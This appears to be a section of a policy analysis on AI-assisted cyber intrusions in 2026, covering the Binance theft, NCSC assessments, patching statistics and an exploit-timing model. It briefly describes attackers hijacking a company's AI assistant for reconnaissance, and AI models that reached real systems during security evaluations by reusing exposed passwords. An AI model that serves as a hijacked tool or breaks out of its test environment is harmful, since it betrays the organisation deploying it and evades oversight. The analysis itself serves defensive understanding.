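In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's own investigation, the thieves prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element. The other steps needed no AI. The theft is therefore a poor test of how quickly attackers can prepare with AI, but a useful comparison. An exchange holding billions of dollars has good reason to protect itself, and this result, by far the most valuable in any of the autumn cases, took months to achieve.

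North Korea may not have been in a hurry, since a thief loses little by waiting if the money will still be there next month. Public accounts also don't show how much of the time was spent working. Still, a target may take days to answer a convincing job offer that AI can write in seconds.

The hijacked tool also suggests one way to shorten preparation. Companies give AI assistants permission to read mail, search files and run programs. An attacker who took over such an assistant at the munitions plant might learn in an afternoon what would otherwise take several rounds of reconnaissance. The time saved would come from the victim's own AI and would depend on how much the plant had allowed it to do.

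### Old weaknesses, exploited faster

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed many incidents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) and reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These weaknesses included passwords left in published code, badly configured systems and services that didn't require a login.

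The agency thinks the agents are faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. But it says their tools give them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. If so, most of the autumn's victims had not hardened their systems, at least where the attackers got in.

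Agents also leave many traces, which makes them easy to detect. Those tested on the cyber ranges had the same weakness. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be harder to detect, and the Russian group's self-repairing malware suggests that some attackers are already working towards this.

NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in November, assesses the threat up to 2028. Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), and China is probably best equipped to carry one out. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the threat could include ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

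The forecast is less dramatic than it sounds, because it would come true if a criminal locked the office computers of a careless water company. Two Swiss operators suffered AI-assisted break-ins within the month. The agency's chief, Richard Horne, blamed neglect more than new technology. "For decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap," he said (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). In the review itself, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

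In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC expected the most significant change to come from AI that finds flaws and writes exploits. That prediction fits laboratory results better than anything publicly known about real attacks, although the students' zero-days and Google's count for August may be early signs of the change. The NCSC also thought AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws on machines without the latest updates, and the autumn's attacks fit that prediction well.

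### Does any case meet the strong claim?

The table compares the main cases with what the strong claim requires.

| Case | Began without access? | Hardened target? | Result | Known time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Apparently | Unknown | Data theft | Hours for single stages |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Apparently | No | Data theft from websites | Unknown |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Not always | Unknown, but some old keys still worked | Backdoors at nine organisations, mail read at one or more | 11 days of ARTEX use |
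| Educational institutions, 2026 | Apparently | Probably not | Database copied | 18 or 19 days after the break-in |
| Internet provider, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Subscriber records searched | Minutes from the first recovered command |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Over ten days of disruption | Unknown |
| Swiss infrastructure, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Two break-ins, no major disruption | Unknown |
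| Binance, October 2026 | Apparently | Perhaps | $6.3 billion stolen | Months |

Vapor Panda, an espionage group with plausible state links, comes closest. It attacked ministries and defence companies, and broke into several organisations within two weeks of adopting a new tool. An intrusion into one of the nine might meet the strong claim for espionage if that organisation had strong defences and the group didn't use access it already had. CrowdStrike's findings don't show whether either condition was met, and the group may have been studying some of its targets before 17 October.

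None of these cases involved sabotage such as lasting damage to equipment or a planned disruption of an industrial process. Crude attacks on weak targets could already be done in weeks, as Iran showed in 2014 when it needed only about five against Las Vegas Sands. In 2026, one group can make many more attempts at once than before.

### What secrecy can hide

Public cases are a biased sample because they leave out attacks that nobody detected. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed, and analysts can describe AI attacks as noisy partly because they miss the quiet ones. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so it would also miss a government running a capable model on its own computers.

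Victims also withhold information about attacks. The European Commission confirmed the attack on it four weeks after noticing it, and only after POLITICO had reported it. A spokesman said that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective. In Switzerland, the affected organisations came forward voluntarily, so others may have stayed silent.

Prepositioning is the hardest case to detect. A state that had prepared an attack on a power company in six weeks would have no reason to reveal it until it wanted to cut the power. Volt Typhoon stayed hidden for years. By early December 2026, ARTEX had been available for only about five months, and GPT-6.2 Astra for even less time. Even if a state had used AI to prepare such an attack in autumn 2026, investigators might not find it until 2027 or later.

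The weight an analyst should give to the lack of a public case therefore depends on how likely such a case was to become public. Suppose the analyst starts with a 30 percent estimate that some state has already met the strong claim. If such an operation had an 80 percent chance of being public by now, the lack of a public case should lower the estimate to about 8 percent. If the chance were only 20 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent.

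The first figure is more reasonable for a long blackout or a wrecked factory, and the second for stolen documents or an attack held in reserve. The public record is therefore decent evidence that no state has yet used AI to prepare and carry out spectacular sabotage within weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a state could.

Secrecy also hides failures. Security companies write about the intrusions they find, and few victims announce that an AI agent failed to get in. If states had spent the autumn attacking hardened networks with AI agents and failing, the public record would look much as it does now. The NCSC can see more than outsiders because its assessments draw on classified intelligence. Its public warnings still concentrate on familiar weaknesses and faster attacks, which is mild evidence that the secret cases aren't radically different. However, it would probably not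 publish the most sensitive ones.

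## Do defenders using AI take the saved time away?

Defenders using AI take away some of the time attackers save, mostly where software updates automatically. In autumn 2026 software makers used AI to fix flaws at record rates, which should shorten the time that exploits states keep in reserve remain usable. But faster patching hurts slow attackers more than fast ones. It also does little to protect industrial equipment that goes months without an update, and it doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

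### The race to patch

Removing a flaw takes three steps. Somebody has to find it and tell the software's maker, the maker has to release a patch, and every user has to install it. Attackers who find the flaw first can use it until the target installs the patch. Other attackers can wait for the patch, work out the flaw from it, and attack users who haven't installed it yet.

The flaws defenders find can also help attackers. In early 2026 an AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven days. If the munitions plant's contractor had used this product and installed patches once a week, the attackers could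 have got in before the contractor patched it.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) reports that newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. However, it counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. For flaws Google rates as high risk, the rate was about four times higher.

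Google thinks most of the growth came from flaws that makers had already patched. This growth matters more to organizations that patch slowly than to a hardened plant. The low share of exploited flaws shouldn't reassure the plant's operators much, because a state needs only a few flaws and Google can't count exploits that nobody has detected.

### Record numbers of patches

Microsoft was fixing about 100 flaws a month in late 2025 and 14 times as many by October 2026. The table combines figures from *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026), *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026), and *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026).

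| Month in 2026 | Flaws Microsoft fixed |
|---|---|
| July | 570 |
| August | About 620 |
| September | About 972 |
| October | 1,413 |
| November | 1,093 |

Microsoft credits AI with helping it find and fix many software flaws. Other software makers also fixed many, including 213 in a single Chrome release on 3 November.

More flaws in Microsoft's products haven't so far meant more attacks on them. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts 5,552 Microsoft flaws up to the end of November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025, but only 21 that Microsoft marked as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. Patches may be removing flaws before attackers can use them, or most of the extra flaws may be ones attackers would never have bothered with.

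### What Project Glasswing has fixed

Finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. Project Glasswing includes a large search of open-source software, alongside its partners' work on their own products. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had listed 37,966 possible flaws. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's public ledger marked 5,087 as disclosed and 217 as fixed.

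The reviewers had checked 5,008 flaws by 26 August, or about 20 a day. At that rate, the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if the models found no more.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is scathing about these numbers. The company, which tracks vulnerabilities, could credit Anthropic with only 442 of the year's catalogued flaws, or about 0.5 percent, and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. The small number of exploited flaws may mean the discoveries weren't very useful, as VulnCheck suspects, but it is also the result a defensive project should aim for.

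The figure of 217 understates what the project has achieved. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). By June, about 50 initial partners had reported more than 10,000 findings, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026), so some of Microsoft's record patches may be due to Glasswing. The open-source count has also risen, reaching 629 by the end of November according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Some of that increase may be earlier fixes that were recorded late, since VulnCheck says Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally.

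Even 629 is about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had disclosed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of people to check findings. The new service scans projects whose maintainers ask for it, but VulnCheck says it leaves maintainers to check the findings. By November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

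An attacker doesn't face this backlog, because one good flaw in the right product is enough, the attacker can test an exploit by running it, and nobody else has to approve the result. The backlog is also a risk, because a list of thousands of confirmed but unfixed flaws would be very useful to a spy agency that stole it.

### Equipment that rarely gets a patch

A browser can download an update overnight and install it at the next restart. The munitions plant can't update its production line this way, because it might have to stop the line to install an update, and a faulty one could damage equipment or spoil a batch.

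RAND's study for the Marine Corps found that makers of industrial control systems also release updates much less often than phone makers do. If a plant installs updates only during an annual shutdown, one released at a random time will wait another six months on average. By comparison, attackers took four days to start using the BeyondTrust flaw.

Some equipment no longer gets patches because its maker has stopped supporting it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief, criticised organisations for keeping such systems running to save money. If AI finds a flaw in one of these systems, its owner can only isolate or replace it.

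The plant therefore relies on keeping attackers away from the production line, so the office network and the contractor's remote login matter more. Chris Goettl of the security company Ivanti told Krebs that 44 percent of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2026 were in network-edge devices, remote-access products and tools for managing computers. He suggests fixing actively exploited flaws first, since the US government's list of them includes only about one in 440 of the year's flaws. That is sensible against criminals who attack everybody, but a state attacking one plant may use a flaw that isn't on the list because nobody has seen it exploited before.

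### When to use an exploit and when to save it

A state with an exploit in reserve can use it now or save it for a more important occasion. Using it may reveal it, but waiting gives somebody else time to find and patch the same flaw. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, published a simple mathematical model of this choice. They call the means of attack a "resource", which may combine several exploits or include an insider. It has two important properties:

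- **Stealth (S)** is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period, say a year later, if its owner uses it now.
- **Persistence (P)** is the probability that it will still work then if its owner doesn't use it now.

Persistence here describes an unused exploit, not an intruder's ability to stay inside a network.

The stakes, meaning how much the owner would gain from an attack, vary from year to year. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the odds for later years. The best policy is to choose a threshold T, use the resource whenever the stakes are at least T, and otherwise wait. The value of the resource is then:

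V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

Here q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do. A gain next year is worth only w times as much as the same gain now. The owner calculates V for every possible threshold and chooses the one with the highest V.

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year. As in Axelrod and Iliev, w is 0.9 and S is half of P, so using the resource halves its chance of surviving. Consider a durable exploit with P = 0.9 and S = 0.45. If the threshold is 3, four of the six rolls reach it, so q is 4/6 and G is 4.5, the average of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The top of the fraction is 3 and the bottom is 0.19 + 0.27 = 0.46, so V is about 6.52. Every other threshold gives a lower value, so the owner should save the exploit in years when the roll is 1 or 2.

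If faster patching cuts P to 0.3 and S to 0.15, the best threshold falls to 1, which means the owner does best to use the exploit immediately, however low the stakes. Then q is 1, G is 3.5, and V is 3.5/0.865, or about 4.05. The exploit has lost 38 percent of its value.

The first case roughly matches past data. If exploits fail at a constant rate, RAND's average life of 6.9 years for a zero-day corresponds to a P of about 0.87. On the same assumption, the second case's P of 0.3 corresponds to an average life of ten months. The second case is only an illustration, because nobody has published a measurement for late 2026.

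P seems to be falling, at least for flaws that AI can find. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explains that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Axelrod and Iliev cite an older finding that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of browser flaws over three years. In November, more than 1,600 of the 7,349 public entries in Anthropic's ledger were marked as duplicates, up from two in September. VulnCheck sees these as flaws that others got to first, but some could be repeats within Anthropic's own list, so this share isn't directly comparable with the older rediscovery rate.

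### What faster patching does to a stockpile

Axelrod and Iliev wrote about the market for zero-days, but their argument applies to AI too. They expect that if more people look for flaws, each exploit will stay usable for less time and become cheaper, and its owner will use it sooner. A state with a large stockpile of browser exploits in 2026 therefore has reason to worry that Google or Microsoft will soon fix the underlying flaws.

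Finding flaws as a state needs them becomes more attractive. In the model, an exploit that stops working is lost permanently. If a state could instead always make a new one in time, it would have a working exploit every year whether or not it had used the last one, so S and P would both effectively be 1. The best threshold would be 1, and the value would be 3.5/0.1 = 35, before subtracting the cost of making the exploits.

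AI wouldn't have to succeed every time for this to be worthwhile. If each year's attempt had only a one-in-five chance of success, the value would be 7, slightly more than the durable exploit's 6.52. This comparison favors AI because it leaves out the cost of running the model and paying the people who guide it, and assumes that the exploit is ready before the opportunity passes. But XBOW needed only six days and about $40,000 in model usage for its Chrome chain, so a government could afford many failures.

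Faster patching disrupts slow operations more than fast ones. An exploit with a 30 percent chance of lasting a year has a 9 percent chance of lasting two years, but about a 91 percent chance of lasting four weeks. The average life of an exploit would have to fall from ten months to about one month before a four-week operation became unreliable, because the exploit would then have only a 40 percent chance of surviving that long. Until then, patching gives attackers a reason to prepare faster but does little to stop those who are able to.

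An attack on the munitions plant might need exploits for a browser, Windows and an industrial controller. If these have independent chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.95 of lasting a year, the chance that all three will still work is only 14 percent. A state could instead keep the controller exploit for years and use AI to make the other two just before the attack. If the controller is a common model, any serious cyber power could have an exploit for it in its general stock, so a state could prepare this way without having chosen the plant in advance.

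### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both cyber attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." That timeline was for how soon AI would change cyber operations, so it isn't evidence that preparing an operation will take months instead of years. In September, attacks still hadn't increased as much as patches had. By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

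Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out Chismon's argument. An attacker's AI gets clear feedback because an exploit either works or doesn't, but defensive work often has no such test. If nobody breaks into the munitions plant this month, its managers can't tell whether a new firewall rule stopped an attack or nobody tried.

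Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack may do the attacker little harm, but defenders work on systems that their organisation needs. A bad patch could cut off remote access, and a bad firewall rule could stop part of the business. One of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' AI defenders made every server unreachable. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it, which slows defenders down. He recommends starting with low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports about threats. To judge the risk of automating anything else, organisations should consider how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, and whether they can predict and reverse its effects.

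His argument is weaker for finding flaws and writing patches, where defenders can get clear feedback too. A software maker can test whether an exploit still works against the patched program, then run the usual tests to see whether anything else has broken. The automated systems in DARPA's contest patched most of the planted flaws this way. AI can therefore help Microsoft produce patches quickly even if the plant can't trust it to reconfigure the network at night.

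Attackers targeting one organisation are constrained too. A failed exploit can reveal them, and once inside a network they can't always tell whether anyone has noticed them. Chismon's contrast fits criminals attacking hundreds of companies better than a state trying to enter a single plant undetected.

Schneier is more hopeful. He considers the flood of patches a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He predicts that the number of flaws found will keep rising as AI gets better at finding them, then fall as AI runs out of flaws to find, but he doesn't know when. Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security business, also expects code to become harder to exploit than ever once developers build AI into their work. But he warns in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026) that the transition will be dangerous.

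Flaws run out only if they are fixed faster than new code adds them. Suppose a product has 2,000 flaws that AI can find, its maker fixes 300 a month, and new versions add 50 a month. The flaws would run out in eight months. If new versions added 300 a month, the number would never fall. Axelrod and Iliev thought in 2014 that new releases kept renewing the supply of flaws. A better model could also find flaws that earlier ones had missed, and a state that got it first could search before the defenders did.

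The NCSC as a whole expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour, though it says they will need investment and clear direction to use that advantage. Martin reports that Britain is putting £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million into a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. An earlier trial on government networks found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical. Chismon's warning is mostly about the present, so it and the agency's longer-term forecast could both be right.

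### Ways in that no patch closes

On 1 December 2026, after OpenAI's models had taken over the Zero Energy range, the NCSC told all organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row* (Greig, 2026) reports that US civilian agencies had until the end of November, almost three weeks, to fix an Outlook flaw that attackers were already exploiting.

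Patching within hours would protect the plant against most attacks built from published patches. It might not have protected Zero Energy, where a mistake in how AISI set up the range gave the models their head start. Software makers can't patch an organisation's own configuration mistakes, but defenders can use AI to look for them.

Patching a flaw also doesn't undo what an attacker has already done with it. The Outlook flaw could leak information that let an attacker log in as the user. Installing the patch prevents further theft, but a login stolen the day before may keep working until somebody changes or cancels it. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who has already used the flaw it fixes to install a backdoor.

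Stolen logins are also an easy route for AI. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Vapor Panda's break-in in Greece similarly used old keys. A hardened target can require more than a password to log in, a defense that doesn't depend on finding software flaws faster than attackers do.

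An insider is harder to remove than a software vulnerability. Axelrod and Iliev's model also covers insiders and social engineering, and an engineer willing to help an attacker is no less useful after Microsoft releases 1,000 patches. If exploits lose value faster than insiders do, states will have more reason to recruit people. Recruitment is slow, so this could offset some of the time AI saves. But defenders would first have to close the quicker routes into the plant, including the contractor's remote login.
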